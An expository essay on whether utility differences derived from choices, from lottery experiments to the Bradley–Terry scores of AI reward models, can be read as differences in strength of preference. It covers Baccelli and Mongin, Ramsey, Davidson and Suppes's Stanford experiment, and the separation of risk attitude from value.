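# Can utility differences derived from choices be read as preference differences? From lotteries to AI reward models

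## What a utility difference is, and what reading it as a preference difference claims

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options a person likes better. Economists and psychologists fit such functions to people's choices between goods or between gambles. AI developers do something similar when they build a reward model, a neural network that scores a language model's responses and is usually trained on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. A utility difference is the gap u(w) − u(x) between the numbers for two options w and x. A preference difference, or strength of preference, is how much more the person prefers w to x, which may be more or less than how much they prefer y to z. Economists have argued since the early twentieth century over when, if ever, a utility difference measures a preference difference.

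Suppose a reward model scores three answers to the same prompt 0, 1 and 4. The third answer is 3 points above the second, and the second is 1 point above the first. Reading these differences as preference differences means claiming that the people who made the comparisons prefer the third answer to the second three times as strongly as they prefer the second to the first. The scores alone don't justify that claim, which also depends on which other sets of numbers would have fitted the same evidence equally well and on what the evidence was about.

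### What a ranking leaves open

Suppose first that the only evidence is a person's ranking of the options. A preference ordering is a relation, "at least as good as", that is complete (it covers every pair of options) and transitive (if w is at least as good as x, and x as y, then w is at least as good as y). A utility function u represents the ordering if u(w) ≥ u(x) exactly when the person holds w to be at least as good as x. If the function is meant only to represent the ordering, any increasing transformation of it (one that keeps the numbers in the same order) represents the ordering equally well. Economists then call the utility ordinal.

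| Scale | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Gap, first to second | Gap, second to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Square root | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth root | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Square | 0 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Double and add 5 | 5 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

All five rows rank the answers the same way. The square root makes the two gaps equal, the fourth root makes the upper gap smaller than the lower one, and squaring makes the upper gap fifteen times the lower one. So a ranking alone supports neither "three times as strongly" nor the weaker claim that the upper gap is larger.

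The last row multiplies utility by a positive number and adds a constant. This is a positive affine transformation, f(u) = au + b with a > 0, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. It multiplies every gap by a, so the order of the gaps and their ratios stay the same. Utility that is unique up to positive affine transformations is cardinal, in today's usual sense.

Many economists conclude that differences mean nothing at all under ordinal utility. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, showed that this goes too far. The gap from the first answer to the third exceeds the gap from the second to the third in every row of the table, and it would do so under any increasing transformation, because the larger step contains the smaller one. Baccelli's definition collects all the comparisons of this sort. The difference of a over b is at least as large as the difference of c over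 d in three cases:

- a is at least as good as b, while c is no better than d;
- both are steps up, and the step from d to c lies inside the step from b to a;
- both are steps down, and the drop from b to a lies inside the drop from d to c.

A ranking does not determine which of two steps is larger when the steps do not overlap, as with the three scored answers, or when they overlap only partly. Four distinct options can be strictly ordered in 24 ways, and in 8 of them the order does not determine whether the step from b to a is larger than the step from d to c.

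The comparisons of differences that a plain ranking does settle also behave as differences should. One condition on differences, concatenation, is that steps add up: if the step from b to a is at least as large as the step from d to c, and the step from e to b is at least as large as the step from f to d, then the step from e to a is at least as large as the step from f to c. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson saw no reason why anyone's preferences should obey this "arbitrary restriction". Baccelli proves that the comparisons implied by a plain ranking always obey it, along with all the other standard structural conditions except completeness. On this account, cardinal utility differs from ordinal utility in that it also compares the pairs of differences that a ranking leaves undecided.

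This corrects what textbooks and papers commonly assert, but it helps little with the reward scores, because a ranking still cannot compare the gaps between neighbours.

### Comparing differences directly

One way to fill the holes is to start from richer evidence. Let wx ≽ yz mean that the person prefers w to x at least as much as y to z. This relation involves four options, whereas an ordinary preference involves two. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016), a study of the philosopher Patrick Suppes's work on utility, gives the example of someone who prefers hot chocolate to coffee more intensely than tea to herbal tea. In general, a ranking of the four drinks cannot express that comparison.

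To get from such judgements to numbers takes a representation theorem. A theorem of this type lists conditions, or axioms, on a relation and proves that a relation satisfying them has a numerical counterpart of a specified form. For the four-place relation the form is

wx ≽ yz if and only if u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

The theorem usually has a second part, on uniqueness, which defines what other utility functions would work equally well. Here u is unique up to positive affine transformation if the set of options is rich enough.

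That proviso matters when there are few options. Suppose a person considers only the three answers and judges the step from the second to the third to be larger than the step from the first to the second. Scores of 0, 1 and 4 fit that judgement, but so do 0, 1 and 100, or 0, 1 and any other number above 2. The judgement settles which step is larger, but not the ratio between them. *Determinateness of the Utility Function* (Basu, 1982) makes the general point about the debates of the 1930s that the ability to compare differences does not by itself yield cardinal utility, though it does if the utility function is continuous and the options form a connected space, roughly one without gaps.

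More options would help. Suppose two further answers fall between the second and the third, and the person judges every step along the chain to be equal to the step from the first answer to the second. Any function of the required form must then give all four steps the same length. If the first answer is set at 0 and the second at 1, the others must be 2, 3 and 4. "Three times as strongly" now has a definite meaning, because the difference between the second and third of the original answers consists of three steps, each as strong as the step from the first to the second. Measurement theorists call such a chain a standard sequence, and it serves the same purpose as identical rods laid end to end to measure length.

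Even then the number three rests on a convention. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility function absolutely cardinal if it is unique up to positive affine transformation without restriction, and relatively cardinal if it has that uniqueness only within a chosen form of representation. They show with an exponential that the four-place relation supports only relative cardinality. Apply the exponential function to both sides of the inequality above and define u′ = exp(u). The order of the two sides does not change, and the condition becomes

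wx ≽ yz if and only if u′(w)/u′(x) ≥ u′(y)/u′(z).

Exponentiating the scores 0, 1 and 4 gives 1, about 2.7 and about 54.6, which turns differences into ratios. The new scores are not a positive affine transformation of the old ones, yet they encode the same judgements about strength. The ratio of the third score to the second is now 20.1, and the ratio of the second to the first is 2.7. Someone who measured strength by the size of these ratios would conclude that the preference for the third answer over the second is more than seven times as strong as the preference for the second over the first, whereas the differences on the original scale make it three times as strong.

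In both formats, the preference for the third answer over the second is the stronger one. How many times stronger depends on the format, because equal steps add in one and multiply in the other. Baccelli and Mongin do not regard this as an objection to measuring preference differences, and that seems right, because a function can represent which differences are larger without being absolutely cardinal. But anyone who reports a multiple should specify the format in which it holds.

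### Three claims inside ordinalism

Most economists of the last century would have stopped the discussion earlier, by denying that there are any preference differences to measure. The theory of consumer demand turned out to need only a ranking of baskets of goods, and John Hicks, in 1939, proposed to reject every concept that could not be derived from a map of the consumer's indifferences. Baccelli and Mongin break the resulting doctrine, ordinalism, into three tenets:

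1. Utility functions merely represent preferences.
2. Preferences merely rank the options.
3. Choices merely inform an observer of that ranking.

As Baccelli and Mongin observe, the common argument that utility must be ordinal because it only represents preference also needs the second tenet, that preference is only a ranking. If preferences include comparisons of strength, a function that only represents preference can represent those comparisons too. The second tenet also implies that choice can reveal only a ranking. The converse does not hold, because someone can accept that preferences come in strengths and still hold that choices never show them.

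Dividing the doctrine this way separates three questions about a gap such as the 3 points between two answers. The first, a mathematical one, is whether the difference is well defined, meaning that all the functions of the chosen format that fit the evidence equally well give the same result about which gap is larger, or by what multiple. The second is whether choices can reveal the difference, or whether it takes introspection and questioning. The third is whether the difference measures strength of preference or something else that obeys the same arithmetic.

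These questions can have different answers. A person who reports her feelings carefully and consistently enough might supply well-defined differences in strength of preference, even though none of her choices revealed them. An experimenter might also derive well-defined differences from choices but be measuring something else, such as the person's dislike of risk. Baccelli and Mongin hold that what a utility representation means depends on the interpretation of the axioms behind it. If no axiom concerns strength of preference, the differences between utilities do not represent it either.

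### How economists came to the question

*How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* (Moscati, 2013) traces cardinal utility to a discussion that Vilfredo Pareto, the founder of the ordinal approach, started and that came to a head between 1934 and 1938. In a passing remark in his *Manual* of 1909, Pareto allowed that a consumer might know whether moving from basket x to basket w satisfied him more than moving from z to y. He then set such comparisons aside as too imprecise for science.

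Ragnar Frisch, a Norwegian economist, took them more seriously. Frisch (1926), in *Sur un problème d’économie pure*, described a person's holdings of goods as a position and a gain or loss as a displacement from it. His axioms of the "first kind" concern choices between displacements from one position. They determine the ratios of the goods' marginal utilities at that position, which is enough for the theory of exchange, but not how large marginal utility is at one position compared with another. His axioms of the "second kind" concern a person who knows that he will be in two different positions on two occasions, and who chooses between a displacement in one and a displacement in the other. These make marginal utilities comparable across positions and leave a single arbitrary unit for the whole person. Frisch thought that utility becomes a quantity only at that stage, and that it is probably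 impossible to fix the unit objectively across people.

Baccelli and Mongin consider this a formalization but not a proper axiomatization. Frisch did, however, frame the comparisons as choices, which others in the following decade said was impossible. In 1934 Oskar Lange revived Pareto's remark and claimed that a person able to compare such transitions would have a cardinal utility function, but his sketch of a proof was unsound. R. G. D. Allen replied in 1935 that the new assumption "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice" and that only introspection, or questioning others about their experience, could support it. Of the three tenets, Lange's programme gave up the claim that preference is only ranking, and Allen's comment shows that the claim about choice was still accepted.

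Lange's argument lacked axioms on a four-place ordering and a proof that they yield a suitably unique utility function. The mathematician Franz Alt supplied both in 1936. His result was one of the first representation theorems, but economists were slow to notice it. *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (Hosoya, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for Alt's system to have a continuous utility function, and for that function to be concave. The condition for concavity extends Gossen's first law, the principle that each further unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before. This principle compares differences in satisfaction, so a ranking alone cannot express it.

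Samuelson worked out conditions for cardinality but remained unconvinced that people's preferences satisfy them. According to *On the shoulders of giants* (Fiévet, 2022), he disagreed with Lange less about mathematics than about how people consider transitions between allocations of goods. No theorem could have settled that question, but Allen's objection would fail if some kind of choice did carry information about differences.

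### Two kinds of choice that yield differences

A lottery is an option that yields one of several outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose someone ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, and can have either the second of the three answers for certain or a coin toss between the first and the third. On the original scores the toss is worth 2 and the sure answer 1, so the person takes the toss. On the square-root scale both are worth 1, and on the fourth-root scale the toss is worth only 0.71 and the sure answer still 1. A single choice can therefore distinguish scales that rank the three answers identically. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's general theorem, utility is again relatively cardinal, this time within the expected-utility format, so choices between lotteries yield well-defined differences. It is less clear whether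 these differences measure strength of preference, because a person can also turn down the toss out of caution.

A reward model draws on the frequency of choice. Annotators, who may be people or AI systems, see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better, and developers fit the scores to many such verdicts. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, the probability that an annotator chooses a over b is

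P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

This is the logistic function of the reward gap r(a) − r(b). A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives a probability close to one. With scores of 0, 1 and 4, the model predicts that annotators will choose the second answer over the first about 73 per cent of the time, and the third over the second about 95 per cent of the time. In odds, that is 2.7 to 1 and 20.1 to 1, the ratios the exponential produced above. The odds express as ratios the same predictions that the scores express as differences.

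So the 3-point gap is primarily a forecast of how often one answer will beat another. An answer might win often because annotators strongly prefer it, but it can also win often because they agree that it is slightly better. If the third answer only corrects a spelling mistake in the second, it could win 95 comparisons in 100 without any annotator caring much about the difference.

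## Deriving utility differences from choices between lotteries

Choices between lotteries carry information about utility differences because a person who takes a gamble accepts the chance of a worse outcome in return for the chance of a better one. *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, by Schmeidler and Wakker, credits Daniel Bernoulli with the idea that people rank gambles by expected utility, which he proposed in 1738 to resolve a puzzle about a coin-tossing game. Bernoulli assumed the expected utility formula, and in the 1940s von Neumann and Morgenstern derived it from conditions on preferences.

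### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns a person's preferences over all lotteries on a given set of outcomes. A mixture of two lotteries P and R is a lottery that yields P with some probability and R otherwise. In the form that textbooks now use, there are three axioms:

- The preferences are an ordering, so they are complete and transitive.
- They are continuous. If P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q and some other mixture is worse.
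- They satisfy independence. If P is at least as good as Q, then a 30 per cent chance of P is at least as good as a 30 per cent chance of Q, provided that the other 70 per cent yields the same third lottery in both cases. The same holds for every other percentage.

In *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, Moscati explains that the theory requires a person to understand even complicated probabilities correctly, accept them without distortion, and get no pleasure or displeasure from gambling itself.

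If a person satisfies the axioms, there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that she holds P to be at least as good as Q exactly when E(u, P) ≥ E(u, Q), where E(u, P) is the expected utility of P. This function is her vNM utility. The theorem also shows that u is unique up to positive affine transformation within this formula, which makes it relatively cardinal in Baccelli and Mongin's sense.

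The standard gamble turns the theorem into a procedure. Choose two outcomes, say $500 and $1,000, and set u($500) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1, which is allowed because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Then look for a gamble between the two that the person finds exactly as good as $600 for certain. In Moscati's example she is indifferent when the gamble gives a 0.6 chance of $1,000 and a 0.4 chance of $500, so

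u($600) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The utility of $600 is the chance of the better prize that makes the gamble as good as $600. The utility difference is 0.6 between $500 and $600 and 0.4 between $600 and $1,000, so on this person's scale the first $100 above $500 adds more utility than the next $400.

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage suggested in 1948 how to test such numbers. Suppose the same person is also indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a gamble with a 0.2 chance of $10,000 and a 0.8 chance of $500. Then 0.2 × u($10,000) = 1, so u($10,000) = 5. A gamble with a 0.12 chance of $10,000 and a 0.88 chance of $500 therefore has an expected utility of 0.6, equal to the utility of $600. If she is not indifferent between that gamble and $600, she does not maximize expected utility, and the scale cannot be relied on to predict her choices.

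### Comparing two gaps with an even chance

A standard gamble measures a gap as a fraction of another gap. A single choice can also show which of two gaps is larger without measuring either. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x. If she maximizes expected utility, then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x).

Multiply both sides by 2:

u(w) + u(z) > u(y) + u(x).

Subtract u(x) + u(z) from both sides:

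u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

Each step is reversible, so the choice and the inequality are equivalent. With the four drinks from Baccelli and Mongin's example, if someone prefers an even chance of hot chocolate or herbal tea to an even chance of tea or coffee, then her utility difference between hot chocolate and coffee is larger than the one between tea and herbal tea. This inequality has the same form as a direct judgement of strength of preference, but she has made no such judgement. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned in 1957 against treating the two as the same.

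To compare two utility differences directly, an experimenter needs an event that the person considers exactly as likely as not. Suppose instead that she thinks an event has a probability of two thirds, and she chooses an option that yields w if the event happens and z if it does not over one that yields x if it happens and y if it does not. Her choice shows only that twice the utility difference between w and x exceeds the utility difference between y and z.

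When the gaps are neighbours, x and y are the same outcome, so the even chance of y or x yields x for certain. The person is then comparing a gamble with a sure thing, so comparing neighbouring gaps this way requires assuming that certainty has no special attraction.

### Why Ramsey derived the probabilities too

The calculation for $600 assumed that the person treats the stated probability of 0.6 as 0.6. Suppose instead that her utility rises linearly with money between $500 and $1,000, so that u($600) is 0.2. She would give the same answer to the standard gamble if she treated the 0.6 chance of $1,000 as a 0.2 chance. That would be an extreme distortion, but her one answer doesn't rule it out. The equation has two unknowns, her utility and her subjective probability (the degree to which she expects the event), and the standard gamble assumes that the second equals the stated probability.

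Researchers were already facing the problem by 1950. Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, had just carried out the first experiment to measure vNM utility from real gambles, in which Harvard students and National Guardsmen bet small sums on poker dice. They told their subjects the odds and calculated utilities on the assumption that the subjects believed them. Mosteller and Nogee noted that one could as plausibly assume that utility is linear in money and use the same data to calculate subjective probabilities. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, saw no more reason to accept one assumption than the other. Psychologists who studied betting had meanwhile found that people tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones.

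Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had sketched a way out in a 1926 essay. He proposed finding an event with a subjective probability of one half, using it to determine utilities, and then using those utilities to measure the subjective probabilities of all other events. He could identify the first event from a pattern of indifference alone, without measuring its probability beforehand, so the method avoids its apparent circularity.

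Take two outcomes x and y that the person does not like equally. Offer her x if the event occurs and y if it does not, or else y if it occurs and x if it does not. If she is indifferent, and remains so for every pair of outcomes, the event is what Baccelli and Mongin, following Ramsey, call ethically neutral. Let s be the event's subjective probability. Her indifference means that

s·u(x) + (1 − s)·u(y) = s·u(y) + (1 − s)·u(x),

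which rearranges to (2s − 1)(u(x) − u(y)) = 0. Since the two utilities differ, s must be one half. The argument uses no figure for any utility, only the fact that one outcome is better than the other. It does require that such an event exist. Baccelli and Mongin observe that a person could have perfectly orderly preferences over uncertain prospects without being indifferent in this way for any event, and then the procedure could not begin.

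### The finite system of Davidson and Suppes

Ramsey only sketched his axioms. In *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) turned his strategy into a theorem that experimenters could test with a limited number of choices. They start from a strict ranking of the outcomes, an event E* that passes Ramsey's test, and statements that the person is indifferent between two gambles on the same event. Suppose one gamble gives her w if E* occurs and z otherwise, and another gives her x if E* occurs and y otherwise. If she is indifferent between them, then u(w) − u(x) equals u(y) − u(z). Davidson and Suppes restricted Ramsey's framework in four ways.

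Davidson and Suppes use a finite set of outcomes. Verifying Ramsey's theory or Savage's 1954 theory would take infinitely many choices, and nobody can compare infinitely many alternatives. Physicists also work with infinite sets, such as the moments in an interval of time. Davidson and Suppes thought the precision of physical measurement justified that idealization, whereas it was still an open question whether the theory of choice had any quantitative concepts that could be applied to real people.

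The system requires neighbouring outcomes to be equally far apart in utility. When there are only a few outcomes at unequal distances, comparing the gaps usually does not determine their ratios, as with the three scored answers. Equal spacing does determine them. There were systems without this requirement, including one by Suppes and Muriel Winet that also covered swaps of goods without gambling, but they needed infinitely many outcomes. Equal spacing is a restriction on which outcomes an experimenter may use, not a requirement of rationality, and she has to find suitable outcomes for each person.

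The axioms about gambles concern only indifference. An indifference gives an equation between two utility differences. But a person who must always pick one option never displays indifference, so the experimenter has to approximate it. Davidson and Suppes would have liked to axiomatize the approximation directly, but they had reasons to think that no finite list of axioms could do it.

Finally, no option can be a sure thing, meaning one that yields the same outcome whatever happens. Some people enjoy gambling and others dislike it. If this feeling is equally strong for every gamble, it cancels out when a person compares two gambles but distorts the result when she compares a gamble with a sure thing. Excluding sure things prevents at least this distortion, though Davidson and Suppes did not claim that such a simple assumption explains everything about gambling.

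The ban on sure things explains an otherwise puzzling condition of the theorem, which guarantees a unique scale only if there are at least five outcomes. Call them 1 to 5 in order of preference. With the first four alone, the only informative comparison is between an even chance of 1 or 4 and an even chance of 2 or 3. Indifference there shows that the gap from 1 to 2 equals the gap from 3 to 4, while the gap from 2 to 3 could have any size. The direct way to pin it down would be to compare an even chance of 1 or 3 with 2 for certain, which the ban excludes. A fifth outcome adds two comparisons:

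- 2 or 5 against 3 or 4, which makes the gap from 2 to 3 equal to the gap from 4 to 5;
- 1 or 5 against 2 or 4, which makes the gap from 1 to 2 equal to the gap from 4 to 5.

Now all four gaps must be equal. Utility is unique up to positive affine transformation, and the subjective probabilities are unique without qualification.

Anyone who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, or Ramsey's, also satisfies Davidson and Suppes's, but the converse is false. Davidson and Suppes accepted this weaker theory to stay close to what an experimenter can observe.

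### A worked sequence of money amounts

Davidson and colleagues explain how to find amounts of money that are equally spaced in utility. The example below follows their steps. Its whole-cent amounts lie within the ranges they found for one student, and I treat them as exact. Each gamble depends on an event that the student considers as likely to happen as not. By convention, a loss of 4¢ has utility −1 and a gain of 6¢ has utility 1.

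1. Offer an even gamble between gaining 6¢ and losing some larger amount, against a certain loss of 4¢. The student is indifferent when the larger loss is 11¢. So u(6¢) + u(−11¢) = 2u(−4¢), and u(−11¢) = −3.
2. Offer an even gamble between 6¢ and −4¢, against one between −11¢ and some gain. He is indifferent when the gain is 12¢, so u(12¢) = 3.
3. Offer an even gamble between 12¢ and some loss, against one between 6¢ and −11¢. He is indifferent when the loss is 17¢, so u(−17¢) = −5.
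4. Offer an even gamble between −17¢ and some gain, against one between 6¢ and −4¢. He is indifferent when the gain is 16¢, so u(16¢) = 5.

| Amount | −17¢ | −11¢ | −4¢ | 6¢ | 12¢ | 16¢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Money step from the amount before | – | 6¢ | 7¢ | 10¢ | 6¢ | 4¢ |

Every step adds 2 to utility. It takes 10¢ to cover the step in the middle and only 4¢ to cover the last one.

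The procedure so far does not show that the scale means anything, because almost any amounts the student gave would have produced six utilities. Each answer is used to calculate a new utility, so none is left to test the scale. Davidson and colleagues' main criticism of Mosteller and Nogee was that the pair had assigned numbers without systematically checking the equal intervals those numbers imply. The check has to come from comparisons not used to build the scale. For example, on this scale an even gamble between 6¢ and −17¢ has a total utility of −4, as does one between −4¢ and −11¢. If the student is not indifferent between them, the steps are not equal.

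Once the scale has passed its checks, it can be used to measure the probability of another event. Suppose the student is indifferent between a gamble that yields 12¢ if the event occurs and −4¢ if it does not, and one that yields −11¢ if it occurs and 6¢ if it does not. If s is the event's probability, setting the gambles' expected utilities equal gives 3s − (1 − s) = −3s + (1 − s), so s = ¼. Ramsey's method thus starts with an event of even chance, uses it to measure utilities, and then uses those utilities to measure all other probabilities.

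### The Stanford experiment

Davidson and Suppes, both philosophers, recruited the psychologist Sidney Siegel and ran the experiment at Stanford in 1954. They first described it in the 1955 report, and then in a 1957 book, *Decision Making: An Experimental Approach*. The subjects were nineteen male students who had signed up through the university's employment service for dull work such as stapling, at a dollar an hour. On arrival, each could choose instead to gamble with two hours' pay, $2.00, and keep whatever he had at the end. According to Moscati, payoffs ranged from a loss of 35¢ to a gain of 50¢.

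The experimenters had difficulty finding an event with a subjective probability of one half. They tried a coin, odd against even numbers on a die, and matching against non-matching pairs of coins, but in every case most subjects favoured one side. They then had dice made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, because earlier research had shown that such syllables call almost nothing to mind. All nineteen subjects treated the two syllables as equally likely, to within one cent, the smallest difference the test could detect.

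Subjects who won or lost several times in a row also became more optimistic or more pessimistic and changed their answers to the same offers. So the experimenters rotated three dice marked with different syllables and put off nearly all the rolls until a subject had made all his choices. Subjects then hardly ever changed their minds about a given pair of gambles, so the experimenters could not define indifference as choosing each option half the time, as Mosteller and Nogee had. Instead they varied one payoff by a cent at a time and noted where the subject switched. If he switched between 11¢ and 12¢, his point of indifference was somewhere in that range.

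The ranges widened because each new amount depended on earlier ones. For the student in the worked example, the amount with utility −3 lay between −11¢ and −10¢, and the amount with utility 5 lay between 14¢ and 18¢. For another subject, the amount with utility −5 could have been anything from −18¢ to −7¢. A wide range makes the later checks easier to pass.

The experiment also departed from the 1956 system by comparing a gamble with a certain loss in its opening step. To check whether this distorted the resulting amount, the experimenters measured it again through a choice between two gambles. They had to adjust it for about a third of the subjects, usually by one cent, and took this as tentative evidence that the appeal of gambling has little effect at such small stakes.

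Fifteen of the nineteen subjects passed the checks and yielded utility curves. Two of the others had not wanted to gamble with their pay, and two were very tense and knew they were choosing erratically. Twelve of the fifteen curves were not straight lines, so most of these subjects did not simply choose the gamble with the higher average payoff. The experimenters measured eight subjects again, two of them twice, days or weeks later. In 42 of 48 comparisons the old and new ranges overlapped, and in 23 they were identical. The experimenters also tried to measure the probability that seven subjects assigned to an event with an objective chance of one quarter. They succeeded with five, four of whom put the chance below a quarter.

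### Why the result was inconclusive

Davidson and colleagues concluded that some people, under controlled conditions, choose as if they were maximizing expected utility, and that for such people utility is measurable. That fairly describes fifteen students over an hour or two, but they acknowledged that much depended on the design. The experimenter had to calculate each offer from the previous answers, so he knew during the session which choices would confirm the theory, and an attentive subject could tell that he was looking for the point where their choice would switch. Different subjects faced different offers, which might account for some of the differences between their curves. The method also assumed that a subject who had chosen one gamble over another would always do so, an assumption they called unrealistically strong outside a setting as simple as theirs.

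According to Baccelli and Mongin, Suppes later recognized that the data were inconclusive, partly because a model that allows for errors in people's answers can also allow violations of the axioms. Suppes and Walsh (1959), in *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility*, show how this happened in a companion experiment in the 1957 book, where the prizes were phonograph records. The model for that experiment added a constant to one side of each inequality to fit inconsistent choices. Applied to money, it could give a positive probability to choosing a gamble between 45¢ and −50¢ over one between 50¢ and −45¢, even though the second is better whichever way the die falls. This flaw is in the record model and does not discredit the curves for money.

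Suppes and Walsh replaced the added constant with a multiplier, which rules out such choices, and tested the new model on eight sailors. They fitted a utility curve to each sailor's choices among gambles on seven amounts of money and used it to predict 70 later choices. Of the 560 predictions, 128 were definite and right, 53 were wrong, and 379 fell in the zone where the model allowed the choice to go either way. When they ignored the multiplier and always predicted the option with the higher expected utility, they got 306 right and 222 wrong. Predicting the option with the higher average payoff gave 257 right and 191 wrong. Expected utility produced fewer ties, but with ties left out it was hardly more accurate than average payoff, at 58 per cent against 57.

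In a 1979 passage quoted by Baccelli and Mongin, Luce judged that the Stanford experiments, though careful, "did not lead to a clear decision" on whether expected utility is adequate. Suppes himself had told a conference in 1961 that such studies were still too fragile to support the claims people made for utility theory.

### Two questions about the same gamble

An experimenter can find a point of indifference by adjusting either the amounts of money or the probabilities while holding the other fixed. If expected utility theory is correct, both methods give the same result. Mosteller and Nogee adjusted the money because they thought most people understand amounts of money better than probabilities.

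Two questions of this sort have become standard. A certainty-equivalent question asks what sure amount would be just as good as a given gamble. A probability-equivalent question asks what chance of the better prize would make a gamble just as good as a given sure amount. Suppose someone says that an even chance of $500 or $1,000 is worth $600 to her. If we set u($500) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1, then u($600) = 0.5. If we later ask her what chance of $1,000, with $500 otherwise, would be as good as a certain $600, she should say 0.5. If she says 0.6 instead, her second answer implies that u($600) = 0.6.

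John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, compared the two methods and found that they can yield different curves for the same person. The discrepancy affects the relative sizes of utility differences, which lotteries were supposed to supply. In the example, the answer to the first question makes the utility gap between $500 and $600 equal to the gap between $600 and $1,000, while the answer to the second makes it 1.5 times as large. Expected utility theory implies that the two answers should be the same, so it provides no basis for choosing between them.

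## Do lottery-based differences measure preference or only attitude to risk?

If everyone's answers fitted expected utility perfectly, so that certainty-equivalent and probability-equivalent questions always gave the same curve, utility differences would be well defined. But they could still reflect both how much a person values the outcomes and how she feels about taking risks.

Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, begin with a choice between a certain 500,000 francs and an even chance of 1,500,000 francs or nothing. The gamble pays 750,000 francs on average, yet many people would take the sure amount. This may be because the third half-million matters less to them than the first. If the value of money to someone grows with its square root, 500,000 francs has a value of about 707 and the gamble an average value of about 612, so she would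 take the sure amount even if she did not mind risk. Someone else might value every franc equally and turn the gamble down out of caution. Dyer and Sarin pointed out in *Relative Risk Aversion* (1982) that conventional measures of risk attitude do not separate these two influences.

### Luce and Raiffa's objection

In their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, Luce and Raiffa considered it a fallacy to infer from u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z) that a person prefers w to x more strongly than y to z. An experimenter builds u from the person's choices between lotteries. The person never compares one improvement with another, so u cannot measure such a comparison. The inequality means only that the person would choose an even chance of w or z over an even chance of x or y.

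Baccelli and Mongin apply the objection to Davidson and Suppes's system as well as to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. In both, every axiom concerns choices between uncertain prospects. The axioms do constrain attitudes to risk. Independence, for example, requires a person's attitude to a risk to stay the same whatever larger lottery contains it. Utility differences may therefore have some meaning in terms of attitudes to risk, but they don't measure strength of preference. Davidson and Suppes did call the relation in their 1956 system a difference in preference, but they added no axiom to justify that description. Baccelli and Mongin partly excuse Davidson and Suppes because their main aim was to measure subjective probabilities, and utilities that reflect only attitudes to risk are good enough for that.

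The objection concerns only what the theorems establish. Utility differences may still happen to match preference differences, just as the height of a column of mercury matches the temperature even though length is not defined in terms of heat. But anyone who claims that they match has to show it by some means other than the theorems.

### Two people no lottery can tell apart

Anna and Ben each have three job offers, a, b and c, and both like c best and a least. Both are indifferent between b for certain and an even chance of a or c. If we set u(a) = 0 and u(c) = 1, then u(b) = 0.5 for both. Suppose each also has a value function v, whose differences represent preference differences between sure outcomes.

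| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| vNM utility u of Anna and of Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Anna's value function v | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ben's value function v | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

A lottery that gives b with probability q, c with probability r, and a otherwise has an expected utility of 0.5q + r for both Anna and Ben. They therefore rank all lotteries on the three jobs in the same way, and an observer could not tell them apart by watching them choose between such lotteries. She would have to ask a question that does not involve chance, such as whether moving from a to b is as big an improvement as moving from b to c. Anna would say the two are equal, while Ben would say that moving from b to c is more than twice as big, since 0.7 is about 2.3 times 0.3.

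The difference between them lies in how utility depends on value. Write u = f(v). For Anna, f is a straight line. For Ben, f rises from 0 to 0.5 as value goes from 0 to 0.3, and needs the whole stretch from 0.3 to 1 to rise by another 0.5. Three points do not determine a curve, but one that passes through them is

f(v) = (1 − exp(−1.8v)) / (1 − exp(−1.8)).

At v = 0.3 this gives 0.417/0.835, which is 0.5. The even chance of a or c has an average value of 0.5 for Ben, yet he would exchange it for a guaranteed value of 0.3. He would give up 0.2 of value to avoid the risk, while Anna would give up none.

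Ben's vNM utility is still correct, because its average ranks lotteries as he does. Averaging his value function instead would rank many of them wrongly. But anyone who read his utilities as strengths of preference would conclude that b lies midway between a and c, which Ben would deny. Developers who train a language model to maximize expected reward also face the question of which scale to average.

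### Relative risk attitude

The curvature of f is a person's relative risk attitude, which David Bell and Raiffa called intrinsic risk attitude. If f is straight, as for Anna, the person is neutral to risk. If it bends downwards, as for Ben, the person is averse to risk even after we allow for how much they value the outcomes. If it bends upwards, they seek risk.

For money, the usual measure of risk aversion at an amount x is −u″(x)/u′(x), which economists call the Arrow–Pratt measure. Since u(x) = f(v(x)), the chain rule gives

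u′ = f′(v)·v′ and u″ = f″(v)·(v′)² + f′(v)·v″.

Dividing the second by the first and changing the sign gives

−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ + v′ · (−f″(v)/f′(v)).

The usual measure is therefore a sum. One part, −v″/v′, reflects how quickly extra money loses its value to the person, which has nothing to do with risk. The person's relative risk aversion is −f″(v)/f′(v), which equals 1.8 everywhere on Ben's curve.

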